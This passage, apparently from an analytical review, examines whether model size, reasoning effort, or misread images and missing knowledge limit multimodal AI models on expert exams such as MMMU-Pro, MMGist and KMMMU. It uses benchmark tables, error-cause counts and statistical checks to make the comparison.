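STEM questions, which are mostly mathematics and science problems with figures, gain by far the most, followed by questions from the two expert exams. The three skills that depend mainly on seeing gain two points or less, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the visual encoding limits performance on these skills more than the depth of reasoning does. Medical scores dip by half a point between medium and high effort, but Yuan and colleagues give no error margins for the table, so this could easily be noise.

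STEM scores rise more between low and medium effort (7.1 points) than between medium and high (3.1). Visual logic, which consists of puzzles about shapes and rules, shows the opposite pattern, gaining 0.8 points and then 3.2. Perhaps extra reasoning steps help with puzzles only once the search reaches a certain length, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

Multi-step calculation probably gains most from written reasoning because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer at once, the whole calculation must fit into the few tokens of the answer. Writing out the working lets it store partial results as text and read them back. In the trial balance question from MMMU, a model that has written down total expenses of $52,400 can subtract that number from revenue in the next step instead of handling five figures and two operations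 at once.

Errors also compound over multiple steps. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of such problems. If careful working raises the success rate per step to 97%, it solves about 86%. On a single-step question, the same improvement adds only seven percentage points. Writing out the steps also lets the model check its work, for example by adding up the columns of the trial balance.

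Training also favors technical subjects such as mathematics. The Qwen Team made over 12 million worked solutions to problems with images for its reasoning data, and its long-reasoning training set emphasizes science and mathematics. The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on tasks that a rule or a program can check, such as mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. A diagnosis of a rash from a photograph is harder to check this way, so models probably get less practice at reasoning about it.

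The Qwen Team's scores for GPT-5 follow the same pattern as MMGist. High reasoning effort adds 41 points on MathVerse but only 1.9 on DocVQA, which asks for information printed in scanned documents, and 0.6 on ChartQA, which asks about charts. OpenAI tells developers that raising GPT-5's effort above low adds little to simple retrieval from long texts but "quite a few percentage points" on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of harder questions about scientific charts. GPT-5 could also run Python code on that test.

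The MMGist experiment probably understates how much reasoning helps on expert exams, because even low effort includes some reasoning. But it doesn't show that reasoning matters more than size. At medium effort, GPT-5 beats GPT-5 mini by 9.3 points on STEM, about the five models' average gain from low to high effort. On expert knowledge, GPT-5 leads by 11.7 points, nearly twice the gain from effort. On medical questions it leads by 9.4 points, while the gain from effort is 1.2. The best evidence for the reasoning view therefore comes from calculation, which is a large part of expert exams but not all of them.

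### Matched pairs on Vals AI

The Vals AI leaderboard for MMMU-Pro has nine pairs in which the same model ran with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 79.48 | 80.75 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.10 | 82.95 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.39 | 74.93 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (September 2025) | 72.54 | 75.43 | 2.9 |
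| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.52 | 75.10 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.72 | 77.51 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 68.00 | 71.92 | 3.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 63.70 | 72.66 | 9.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 63.41 | 72.78 | 9.4 |

The reasoning version scores higher in all nine pairs. Each score has a standard deviation of about one point, so the smallest gains could individually be due to chance. But if reasoning made no difference, it would come out ahead in all nine only about once in 500 tries. The Qwen Team separately measured nearly the same gains on MMMU-Pro for two of the models, 4.1 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

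Apart from xAI's two Grok models, each model gains less than four points from reasoning mode. One reason is that Vals AI tells every model to think step by step, so the versions without reasoning mode also write out some working. Vals AI also describes its questions as having four options, while the full MMMU-Pro has up to ten. Having fewer options makes guessing easier and leaves less room to improve. Both choices should make reasoning look less useful than it would against a model that answers immediately.

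The gain from reasoning also shrank between successive versions of some models. Reasoning added 3.9 points to Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in April 2025 but 1.3 in September, because the model's score without reasoning had risen by 11.5 points. It added 3.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.5. Developers may be getting better at training models to reason briefly in ordinary answers, in which case a small gap between the two modes would not mean that reasoning had stopped mattering. A simpler explanation is that the models had fewer hard questions left to get right. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

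Gaining a couple of points of accuracy can take far more tokens and time. According to Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.5 used about 6,400 tokens and 75 seconds per question with reasoning, compared with 2,200 tokens and 20 seconds without it.

### Results that point the other way

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores seem to contradict this view. The Qwen Team's table lists 71.2% on MMMU-Pro with a reasoning budget of only 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and 68.8% with full reasoning. If both scores came from the same test, Google's strongest model of the time would have scored 2.4 points lower with full reasoning.

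The Qwen Team measured the 71.2% but took the 68.8% from the developer's report, so the two scores did not come from the same test. For GPT-5 mini and nano, the Qwen Team's scores differ from OpenAI's by five to seven points at the same effort setting, so a difference of 2.4 points between two evaluators is unremarkable. Where the Qwen Team measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at both settings, the model scored clearly higher with full reasoning on two mathematics benchmarks, MathVerse (82.9% against 65.9%) and We-Math (80.6% against 74.5%). The short budget also limits only the hidden reasoning, so the model could still have written some working in its visible answer.

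This reply is not conclusive. The Qwen Team's scores for GPT-5 mini and nano were lower than OpenAI's. If the same were true of Gemini, the team's own run with full reasoning would have scored below 68.8%, and the reversal would be larger. Longer reasoning probably made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MMMU-Pro, which still counts against the view that reasoning is the main driver of exam scores.

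The Kimi-VL result is harder to dismiss because Yuan and colleagues tested both versions of the model in the same way. Kimi-VL is a small open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. On MMGist, the thinking version averages 25.1% over the seven skills and the ordinary version 25.5%. Thinking raises the STEM score by 3.6 points, consistent with the reasoning view, but lowers the score by 5.7 points on expert knowledge and by 7.2 on diagrams and text in images.

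Filtering MMGist may have hidden some of the benefit of thinking. On the original 23,250 questions, the thinking version led by 6.1 points, 45.8% to 39.7%. Most of that lead must have come from questions that Yuan and colleagues later removed, chiefly because models could answer them without the image or because nearly all models got them right. Defenders of reasoning can argue that the remaining questions are too hard for such a small model to show progress on, while critics can argue that thinking helped Kimi-VL mainly with questions that didn't require much looking. Both could be true, and the published averages don't show how the 6.1 points divide between the two kinds of question.

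The same two models did score differently on another kind of task. In *When Seeing Is not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models play a guessing game, in which the model sees eight images and asks yes-or-no questions to identify the target. The score combines accuracy with the number of questions asked. Kimi-VL's thinking version scored 0.315 and its ordinary version 0.220, while Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 0.653 with thinking and 0.559 without. MiMo-VL, a 7B thinking model, scored 0.610, slightly ahead of the 32B Qwen2.5-VL, which doesn't think, though the 72B Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.698. The game is very different from an exam, and it rewards planning over several turns, where one would expect reasoning to help.

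### Models released since mid-2026

Comparisons of effort settings on expert exams are scarcer for the newest models, partly because Vals AI has stopped running MMMU-Pro on new releases now that the top scores are so close together. On Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, a leaderboard that is still adding models, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort both score 89%, and Gemini 4 Argon, also at medium effort, scores 88%. Medium effort is evidently enough for some models to reach the top scores on this exam. Since these are different models, the scores don't measure how much accuracy any of them would lose at a lower setting.

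In *S1Arena-MM*, from the autumn of 2026, turning thinking on raised accuracy on images for all 13 open models with a thinking mode, including Qwen3.8-27B and two Gemma 4 models, even though each thought was limited to 2,048 tokens. On video, 12 of the 13 improved. These results support the reasoning view more broadly than the Vals AI pairs do, because they cover more models, but the questions are not professional-level exam questions.

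*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports more mixed results for 12 open models on questions about solid objects, such as their volume or how they look from another side. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, thinking helped on some tasks, but exact answers remained unreliable.

More reasoning effort generally raises the strongest closed models' overall scores on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual judgments that people make intuitively. It tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two to four effort levels each. Accuracy on particular skills, however, often peaks at a middle setting. On retrodiction, which means working out what happened before a scene, GPT-6 Astra loses 14 points when effort rises from high to extra high. The paper concludes that deliberation is not the main source of performance on this benchmark. Reasoning is at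 a disadvantage here because the benchmark collects tasks that people do without deliberating, whereas reading a balance sheet or a circuit diagram takes more calculation. Still, the 14-point drop shows that the highest effort setting isn't always best for questions about images.

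## The view that misread images and missing facts set the limit

On the third view, many of the model's errors originate before it starts to reason. If it misreads the image, or never learned a convention that the question depends on, extra reasoning steps only build on the mistake. More parameters should help as long as they help the model learn new facts. Past some point they would stop helping, because the image encoder hardly grows with the rest of the model and some facts are very rare in training data.

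Lee and colleagues hold a version of this view. They conclude that failures on KMMMU come "less from insufficient reasoning depth" than from gaps in local knowledge, official standards and what they call convention-to-label mapping (matching something in the image to its exact technical name). In one of their cases, Korean law defines a "small vehicle" by engine size (1,000 to 1,600 cc) and a "passenger vehicle" by its number of seats (up to 15). Qwen3-VL-235B read the table correctly, but it seems to have translated both Korean terms into the same English expression and then applied the wrong standard. Nothing in the image would have revealed this mistake, however long the model reasoned, whereas the misread trial balance had columns that failed to add up.

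The main evidence for this view comes from researchers who collect a model's wrong answers and sort them by cause.

### Error counts from 2023 to 2026

Besides MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MMGist, three benchmarks come with error counts. *BMMR* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on about 20,000 college-level questions in English and Chinese. *MMLU-Reason* (Tie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,083 hard questions on logic, mathematics, code, maps, science, and space and time. *MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,646 questions about sets of everyday images and excludes any that need expert knowledge, so its error count serves only as a contrast.

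| Model | Exam and year | Number of errors | Who sorted them | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | MMMU, 2023 | 150 | subject experts | perception 35%, knowledge 29%, reasoning 26% |
| GPT-4o | MMMU-Pro, 2024 | 60 | the researchers | reasoning 46% |
| Several models | BMMR, 2025 | 19,000 | GPT-4o | missing domain knowledge, then computation, derivation and reasoning |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | MMLU-Reason, 2025 | errors on 106 questions | not stated | reasoning 43.6%, perception 28.2% |
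| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMR-Life, 2026 | 140 per model | the researchers | reasoning 32%, abstraction 17%, knowledge 17%, perception 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MMGist, 2026 | not stated | not stated | reasoning 41.5%, perception 22.8%, knowledge 17.9% |

The first two rows are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4V and GPT-4o. GPT-4V's errors fit the third view well. The experts traced the root cause of 64% of them to perception or knowledge. Some misreadings were elementary, such as getting the order of items wrong when reading from left to right and top to bottom. In others, GPT-4V relied on text instead of the picture. When asked about a cartoon that shows the United States as a savior, it based its answer on its understanding of the word "imperialism" instead of the drawing. Other errors included misunderstood questions (6%), refusals to answer (3%), wrong answer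 keys (2%) and answers that the scoring script failed to extract (1%).

With GPT-4o, the share of reasoning errors rose from 26% to 46%. The increase is too large to attribute to chance, but the exam had changed along with the model. All 60 errors come from MMMU-Pro's screenshot format. Yue and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o wrote shorter responses in this format, with more description of the image and less analysis. Some of the extra reasoning errors may have occurred because the model wrote out less of its working. Reading the text was not the main difficulty. GPT-4o's transcriptions of the questions matched the originals at about 92%, and telling it to transcribe the question before solving it left its score almost unchanged (49.7% against 49.4%).

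BMMR is the only exam in the table on which missing knowledge is the leading cause of errors. But the 19,000 responses come from a mix of models, and only two of the 24 that Xi and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 40%. The error count therefore probably reflects weak and middling models. A 3B model that gets 14% of college questions right will lack a lot of domain knowledge.

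Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 27 models on MMGist, and its most common errors are reasoning errors. Yuan and colleagues define these as cases where the model sees the image correctly but draws a faulty inference. They count misunderstood questions (10.3%) and calculation errors (7.5%) separately. The perception errors are mostly misidentified symbols and fine details, and the knowledge errors fall mainly in the Expert Knowledge and Medical categories. MMGist also contains visual puzzles, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro gets only 40.4% right. Puzzles require little subject knowledge, so they raise the overall share of reasoning errors. On the exam questions alone, missing knowledge probably accounts for more than 17.9% of its errors.

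### Questions that reasoning mode got wrong

Sorting one model's errors does not show what reasoning mode changes. Lee and colleagues studied this directly by selecting 75 KMMMU questions that Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly without reasoning and wrongly with it. They took 25 each from mathematics and statistics, engineering, and natural sciences. Two authors read every case and settled disagreements by discussion.

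In 18 of the 25 mathematics cases, the reasoning version's working was no worse, but it stopped before fully resolving a plausible or partly correct solution. Incomplete answers were also common in this model's other KMMMU outputs. An unfinished solution is neither a misread image nor a missing fact, so these 18 cases don't support the third view, nor do they show that deliberation misleads models in mathematics. More likely, the model has not learned when to stop, or it ran out of room to finish.

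In engineering and natural sciences, the reasoning version more often settled too early on a wrong reading of the problem. It matched a few cues in the image or text to a familiar type of device, curve or physical situation and then built a coherent solution on that match. In a question about electrical conductivity, the version without reasoning applied the criterion that a material conducts well when its Fermi level, roughly the energy up to which electrons fill the available states, lies in the conduction band. The reasoning version applied a rigid rule about the size of the band gap and wrongly rejected the statement about the Fermi level. It had read the image well enough and had some relevant physics knowledge, so a better image encoder would not have helped.

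The two versions score about the same on nearly every type of image, and Lee and colleagues rarely found a case where one had clearly read the image and the other had not. This supports the third view's claim that reasoning mode did not help the model read images. Its other claim, that misread images and missing facts explain most errors, has less support, because the inspected failures mostly arose after the model had read the image.

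Lee and colleagues also looked at questions that only the reasoning version answered correctly. The gains were clearest on questions that require several outputs, such as open questions with multiple parts and multiple-choice questions with more than one correct option. The version without reasoning often solved these questions but reported only some of the parts. Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model keep track of the required outputs and assemble a complete answer more than it helps the model recover knowledge. So reasoning training makes multi-part answers more complete, although it also leaves some mathematics solutions unfinished.

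Answer format may partly explain why reasoning helps in some subjects and not others. About 96% of the engineering questions have a single correct option, compared with 55% in natural sciences. Reasoning lowered the engineering score by half a point and raised the natural sciences score by 3.6 points. But computer science questions are also 96% single-answer, and reasoning raised that score by 4.8 points, so answer format can't be the whole explanation.

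Because the 75 cases are selected failures, they are weak evidence of how often reasoning hurts. In mathematics and statistics the reasoning version scored six points higher overall, so it must have gained more questions than it lost. Some reversals will be luck, since most KMMMU questions have four options and a model that guesses right once can guess wrong the next time. Counting how many answers the same version reverses between two runs would be a good check.

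### Subjects where neither size nor reasoning helps

The Arts & Design results support the third view better. All 79 questions have a single correct option, so guessing should earn about 25%. Qwen3-VL scores between 22% and 28% at every size from 2B to 235B, with or without reasoning. Lee and colleagues read the failures and found that models often recognized the relevant feature of a technical drawing but chose a closely related term for it, such as "partial projection" instead of "local projection". In one architectural plan, the 235B model recognized the general arrangement of the rooms but classified it as the wrong standard type and justified its choice with a plausible comparison to a villa.

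Still, a stronger model can do much better. On the harder Arts & Design questions in KMMMU-Adv, Gemini 3 Pro scores about 51% and Gemini 3 Flash 48%, while GPT-5 scores 20%. Outsiders can't tell whether the Gemini models do better because they are larger, reason better or were trained on more drawings. The Qwen results show a limit for one model family, but they don't establish a general limit on what size and reasoning can do.

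The mixed General category also has low scores, but for different reasons. Many of its questions come from the Korea Linguistics Olympiad, which asks solvers to infer a system of rules from a few examples. The models typically find some local patterns and then invent the rest. In a question about the official rules for writing Korean in Roman letters, the 235B model explained the use of hyphens reasonably well, but picked the wrong option because it relied on what sounded plausible instead of the exact rule. That looks like a knowledge error, whereas the olympiad questions mostly show weak reasoning from examples, which Qwen3-VL's longer reasoning chains did not fix.

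### One error with two causes

Counting the causes of wrong answers assumes that each wrong answer has a single cause. An engineering question from Lee and colleagues' inspection shows how this assumption can fail. The image is a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine to make a whole system fail. Gates join the branches. Under an AND gate, the system fails only if every branch below the gate fails, while under an OR gate, one failed branch is enough. The question asks at what point the system recovers.

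Suppose two branches have failed, and engineers repair one at step 1 and the other at step 3. If the top gate is an AND gate, the system recovers at step 1, because one branch is working again. If it is an OR gate, the system stays down until step 3. Misreading the gate is enough to produce a wrong answer, even if the rest of the reasoning is correct.

Both versions of Qwen3-VL-32B misread the diagram at first. The version without reasoning corrected the top gate to an AND gate partway through its response and got the right answer. The reasoning version continued to use an OR gate, and the recovery point it derived was consistent with that misreading but wrong.

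This is a perception error, because the first mistake was about what the image shows. It is also a reasoning error, because the model failed to check a reading that its counterpart corrected. Under the rules that Yue and colleagues used for MMMU, it could even be a knowledge error, if the model saw the shape of the gate correctly but did not know which shape means AND. The label matters because each one implies a different remedy. A perception label implies a better image encoder, yet the other version only needed a second look at the diagram. Error counts show where a mistake began, while the third view is a claim about what would fix it. To test that claim, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes, for example by cutting the reasoning short or giving the model a correct description of the image.

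### How the sorting rule shapes the counts

Looking for the root cause also favors whatever comes first in the chain. Yue and colleagues count an error as a reasoning error only if the model got the image and the facts right. Imagine a model that is equally good at all three steps, succeeding 80% of the time at reading the image, 80% at recalling the facts and 80% at reasoning, independently of one another. Out of 100 questions, it misreads 20. Of the other 80 it lacks the facts for 16, and of the 64 that are left it reasons badly on 12.8:

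20 + 16 + 12.8 = 48.8 wrong answers

The shares of errors are then 41% perception, 33% knowledge and 26% reasoning, close to the experts' figures for GPT-4V (35%, 29% and 26%). Real exam questions are not this tidy, and the three skills surely aren't independent. But the example shows that perception can be the largest category of error even when the model is no worse at seeing than at reasoning.

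The labels also differ between studies. Tie and colleagues have no category for missing knowledge, so they most likely count such errors as reasoning errors. Their conclusion that reasoning, not vision, is the main bottleneck may still hold, but their 43.6% can't be compared directly with the 41.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues have a separate category for abstraction errors, such as failing to make an association, which other researchers would probably call reasoning errors. They also label 17% of errors as knowledge errors on a benchmark that excludes questions needing expertise, so "knowledge" there must mean something broader than the subject knowledge that an exam tests.

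The error samples are small and not always representative. If perception and reasoning errors were equally common in GPT-4V, a sample of 150 would still show a gap of nine points or more between them about one time in six. The share of reasoning errors among GPT-4o's 60 cases could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 59%. In mathematics, 18 out of 25 solutions were unfinished, which gives a range of about 52% to 86%. Li and colleagues took 20 errors from each of seven types of reasoning, regardless of how often the model failed at each. GPT-5 got roughly 211 spatial questions wrong and 56 deductive ones, so each deductive error counts almost four times as heavily as a spatial one.

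The BMMR count is large enough to avoid this problem, but it depends on the judgment of GPT-4o, which answers only 25% of BMMR's questions correctly. Deciding whether a model failed for lack of domain knowledge requires knowing what knowledge the question called for, and on most of these questions GPT-4o could not have supplied it unaided. In another part of their work, Xi and colleagues checked automated grading and found that GPT-4o and college students each agreed with a specially trained grading model on about 90% or more of reasoning steps. That check tested whether a step was right, which is easier to judge than why it went wrong.

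Human sorters can only go by what the model wrote. If a model misreads a graph and never mentions the value it read, the error can look like a faulty inference. Outsiders don't see GPT-5's raw reasoning at all. Tie and colleagues sorted flaws in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning separately from errors in its answers, and most of the reasoning flaws were inconsistency (41.5%) or overthinking (20.5%). They point out that models can reach right answers through flawed reasoning, so a flaw in the text need not be what caused a wrong answer.

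### What the growing share of reasoning errors means

Despite these faults, the two counts for the strongest models on exam-style material suggest that misread images and missing facts now cause a smaller share of errors. They accounted for nearly two-thirds of GPT-4V's errors but 40.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, slightly less than the share from reasoning errors alone. The share of reasoning errors can grow without any change in reasoning, so these figures do not establish that the third view was right about old models and has since become wrong.

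If the imaginary model from before succeeded at reading images and recalling facts 95% of the time instead of 80%, with its reasoning still at 80%, it would make about 28 errors per 100 questions instead of 49. Of those 28 errors, 18% would be perception errors, 17% knowledge errors and 65% reasoning errors. The share of reasoning errors would more than double because the other errors would be rarer and more questions would reach the reasoning step.

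The scores suggest that something like this has happened. GPT-4V got 44.3% of MMMU wrong, so if the experts' sample was representative, it made about 15 perception errors and 13 knowledge errors per 100 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 32% of MMGist wrong, with about 7 perception errors and 6 knowledge errors per 100, even though MMGist is harder because it leaves out saturated items. Reasoning errors rose from about 12 per 100 to 13, or to nearly 16 if calculation errors are included. The questions differ too much to conclude that models reason no better than they did in 2023. But misread images and missing facts have clearly become less common, which is a problem for the strong form of the third view, in which neither size nor reasoning can remove them. The improvement could have come from larger models, longer reasoning, better image encoders or better training data.

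A weaker form of the view fits the data better. If Gemini 3.1 Pro made no reasoning or calculation errors on MMGist but kept its other errors, its score would rise from 68% to about 84%. It would still get 13 questions in every 100 wrong because of the image or a missing fact. Measured gains from reasoning are far smaller than this possible gain of roughly 16 points. Going from low to high effort added 3.8 points on average for five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Better reasoning could therefore still raise scores substantially, but more effort at the current level of training achieves little of that gain.

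## Comparing size and reasoning within one model family

Size and reasoning may fix the same errors or different ones. For example, a small model may have to reason at length to solve a circuit problem that a 235B model solves without long working. If they fix the same errors, a model that has one gains little from the other, but if they fix different errors, their gains should add up. Testing this requires scores for every size in one model family, with and without reasoning. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* has the fullest published set for an expert exam, with MMMU-Pro scores for six sizes.

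### Qwen3-VL on MMMU-Pro

| Qwen3-VL | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 36.5 | 42.5 | 6.0 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 53.2 | 57.0 | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| 8B | 55.9 | 60.4 | 4.5 | 0.19 |
| 30B-A3B | 60.4 | 63.0 | 2.6 | 0.11 |
| 32B | 65.3 | 68.1 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 235B-A22B | 68.1 | 69.3 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

Without reasoning, the largest model scores 31.6 points higher than the smallest, and more than half of that gain comes from doubling the parameters from 2B to 4B, which adds 16.7 points. Doubling them again to 8B adds only 2.7 points, and the next two doublings, to 32B, add an average of 4.7 points each. From 32B to 235B, the total parameter count grows 7.3-fold, or 2.9 doublings, and the score rises by 2.8 points, about one point per doubling.

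The 16.7 points probably overstate the gain from one doubling, because the 2B model was weak for its size. In the newer Qwen3.5 family, Qwen reports 47.7% for the 2B model with thinking off, 11 points more than Qwen3-VL-2B. Both families still improve steeply up to about 4B and slowly after that. With thinking on, Qwen3.5 scores 31.2% at 0.8B and 50.3% at 2B. Qwen reports 66.3% for the 4B model and 70.1% for the 9B, and The Decoder's news report *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* gives 76.9% for the 122B-A10B model. If those last three scores are also with thinking on, the gains per doubling between successive sizes are roughly 14, 16, 3 and 2 points.

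The gain from reasoning also falls with size, from 6.0 points to 1.2, with small reversals at 8B and 32B. One possible reason is that a model with a high score has fewer wrong answers left to correct. Log-odds allow for this. They are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so the same step in log-odds is worth fewer points as a score nears 100%. At 2B, for example:

ln(0.425 / 0.575) − ln(0.365 / 0.635) = −0.30 − (−0.55) = 0.25

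At 235B the same calculation gives 0.06. If reasoning had been worth 0.25 at every size, it would have lifted the 235B model from 68.1% to 73.3% instead of 69.3%. The ceiling alone therefore doesn't explain the fall. The fall is less steady when the net gain is measured as a share of the non-reasoning version's wrong answers. That share stays between 7% and 10% from 2B to 32B and drops only at 235B, to 4%.

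Reasoning looks more valuable when compared with adding parameters. The 8B model with reasoning scores 60.4%, the same as the 30B-A3B model without it. The 32B model with reasoning scores 68.1%, the same as the 235B model without it. At 2B, reasoning closes only about a third of the gap to the 4B model. Larger models gain fewer points from reasoning, but matching that gain takes more extra parameters because each further doubling adds so little. On this exam, someone whose hardware holds a 32B model can gain as much by switching to the reasoning version as by moving to a model that needs about seven times the memory.

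### Which gaps are larger than chance

A score of 68% on MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,730), or about 1.1 points. If the errors of two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it would have to exceed roughly three points to be clearly more than chance. The gains from reasoning exceed that threshold at 2B, 4B and 8B, but not at 30B-A3B, 32B or 235B. The gains from size between 4B and 8B and between 32B and 235B don't exceed it either.

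This test is too strict for the reasoning gains, because both versions answer the same questions. The standard error of the gap depends on how often one version is right where the other is wrong, which the published totals don't show. If that happened on a tenth of the questions, the standard error would be about 0.8 points. The gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points would then be statistically significant, but the 1.2-point gain at 235B could still be chance. Reasoning helped at all six sizes, which would happen about once in 64 tries if it made no difference. The gain is 4.8 points smaller at 235B than at 2B, about twice the standard error of that difference even on the strict test. The gain therefore probably does shrink with size, but the small reversals along the way could easily be noise.

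Differences between testers can be as large as the effects of size or reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 VL 8B (Reasoning)* reports 57% for the model that the Qwen Team scored at 60.4%. Comparing that 57% with the Qwen Team's non-reasoning score would suggest that reasoning adds 1.1 points at 8B instead of 4.5. The two testers' scores are closer for Qwen3.5, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 65% at 4B and 69% at 9B.

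The 235B model gains little from reasoning on MMMU-Pro but more on the mathematics problems in MathVision, where reasoning adds 14.3 points at 2B, 5.5 at 30B-A3B and 8.1 at 235B. Many MMMU-Pro subjects involve little calculation, so much of this benefit doesn't show in the exam's average.

### Total or active parameters

The MMMU-Pro score rises with every increase in total parameters in both modes, but not with every increase in active parameters. In order of active parameters, the scores without reasoning are 36.5 (2B), 60.4 (30B-A3B, 3 billion active), 53.2 (4B), 55.9 (8B), 68.1 (235B-A22B, 22 billion active) and 65.3 (32B). The 30B-A3B model beats the 8B model with well under half the active parameters, and the 235B model beats the 32B model with about a third fewer.

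The number of active parameters still matters. The 32B model outscores the 30B-A3B model, which has nearly as many total parameters, by 4.9 points without reasoning and 5.1 with it.

Whether size means total or active parameters also affects how flat the top of the range looks. The 32B model is ordinary and the 235B model is a mixture of experts, so the total rises sevenfold between them while the active count falls. Between the two mixture-of-experts models, both counts rise seven- or eightfold, and the score without reasoning rises by 7.7 points, or about 2.6 per doubling on either count. From 32B to 235B, the gain is only one point per doubling of the total, so some of the apparent flattening comes from the change of design.

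The KMMMU results suggested that reasoning makes up for a lack of computation per token. If so, the 30B-A3B model should gain much more from reasoning than the 32B model. On KMMMU it does, gaining 6.0 points against 2.2, but on MMMU-Pro the gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points respectively. The idea may hold for some kinds of question, but it doesn't hold on MMMU-Pro.

### The baseline problem

The gain from reasoning depends as much on the non-reasoning baseline as on the reasoning model's score. GPT-5 gains 14 to 21 points, while models on the Vals AI leaderboard mostly gain under four, but these gains start from different baselines. Vals AI's step-by-step prompt leads even non-reasoning versions to do some step-by-step work, while GPT-5 at minimal effort does hardly any.

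Changing only the prompt can raise accuracy more than switching to a reasoning version does in the Qwen3-VL grid. In tests by Yue and colleagues, a chain-of-thought prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 12.3 points, twice what Qwen3-VL-2B gains from its reasoning version. GPT-4o's gain varied by subject, from 14.5 points in technology and engineering to 8.2 in science and 1.6 in art and design. The open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained 2.3 points in technology and engineering but lost 17.1 in art and design. Yue and colleagues suspect that models that lost accuracy, such as VILA-1.5-40B, have trouble following instructions and keeping to the required answer format.

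*KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tests the Qwen3-VL models with a stricter baseline. It contains 1,534 questions from the Korean medical licensing exam, with X-rays, scans, heart traces and other images. Each question has five options, and the prompt tells the model to output only the letter of its choice in a fixed data format. A non-reasoning model that follows this instruction cannot write out any working, while a reasoning model still writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

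| Qwen3-VL | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain on the medical exam | Gain on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 45.7 | 65.9 | 20.2 | 3.8 |
| 8B | 53.8 | 74.2 | 20.4 | 4.5 |
| 32B | 76.5 | 83.7 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

In log-odds, the gains on the medical exam are between 3.5 and 5.5 times those on MMMU-Pro. The prompt may not explain all of this difference, because the exams also differ in subject and language. Subject is an unlikely explanation, though, since raising closed models from low to high effort on MMGist added only 1.2 points on medical questions. Even the low setting there includes some reasoning. Most of the benefit may come from the first steps of reasoning, which a letter-only prompt rules out and a step-by-step prompt allows.

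Both baselines are valid, but they measure different things. The letter-only comparison measures the total gain from working through a question. The step-by-step comparison measures what a trained long chain adds to the short working that any recent model can produce, which is closer to the choice that most users face. Comparing a gain over one baseline with a gain over the other is misleading. Evaluators have not settled on either baseline. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Terra in non-reasoning mode used 92,200 output tokens for all of MMMU-Pro, or about 53 per question if the run covered 1,730 questions. That is enough for a sentence or two of working.

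### Differences other than reasoning

The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL are trained separately and differ in more than how long they reason. At all six sizes, the reasoning version scores lower on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. The gap is 66 points out of 1,000 for the 2B model and 45 for the 235B model. The reasoning version's gain on MMMU-Pro is therefore a net effect, and better reasoning may be offsetting weaker text reading.

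Qwen3.5 allows a cleaner comparison because one checkpoint runs in both modes. On the MMMU-Pro questions, Qwen found that thinking raises the 2B model's score from 47.7% to 50.3% but barely changes the 0.8B model's (31.4% without thinking, 31.2% with it). On OCRBench, thinking lowers the 2B model's score by less than one point out of 100, compared with 6.6 points for Qwen3-VL-2B, whose two modes were trained separately. This suggests that much of Qwen3-VL's loss in reading comes from its training, although the two families differ in other ways too. Training may also explain part of Qwen3-VL-2B's 6.0-point gain on MMMU-Pro, since Qwen3.5-2B gains less than half as much.

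Sampling settings can also differ between reasoning modes and model sizes. A model picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, and a higher "temperature" gives the less likely ones a better chance. For Qwen3.5 on image questions, Qwen used a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. For Qwen3-VL's text benchmarks, the Qwen Team gave the small non-reasoning models a higher temperature and a stronger penalty for reusing words than the large ones. If it did the same on images, some of the difference in accuracy between sizes may come from the settings.

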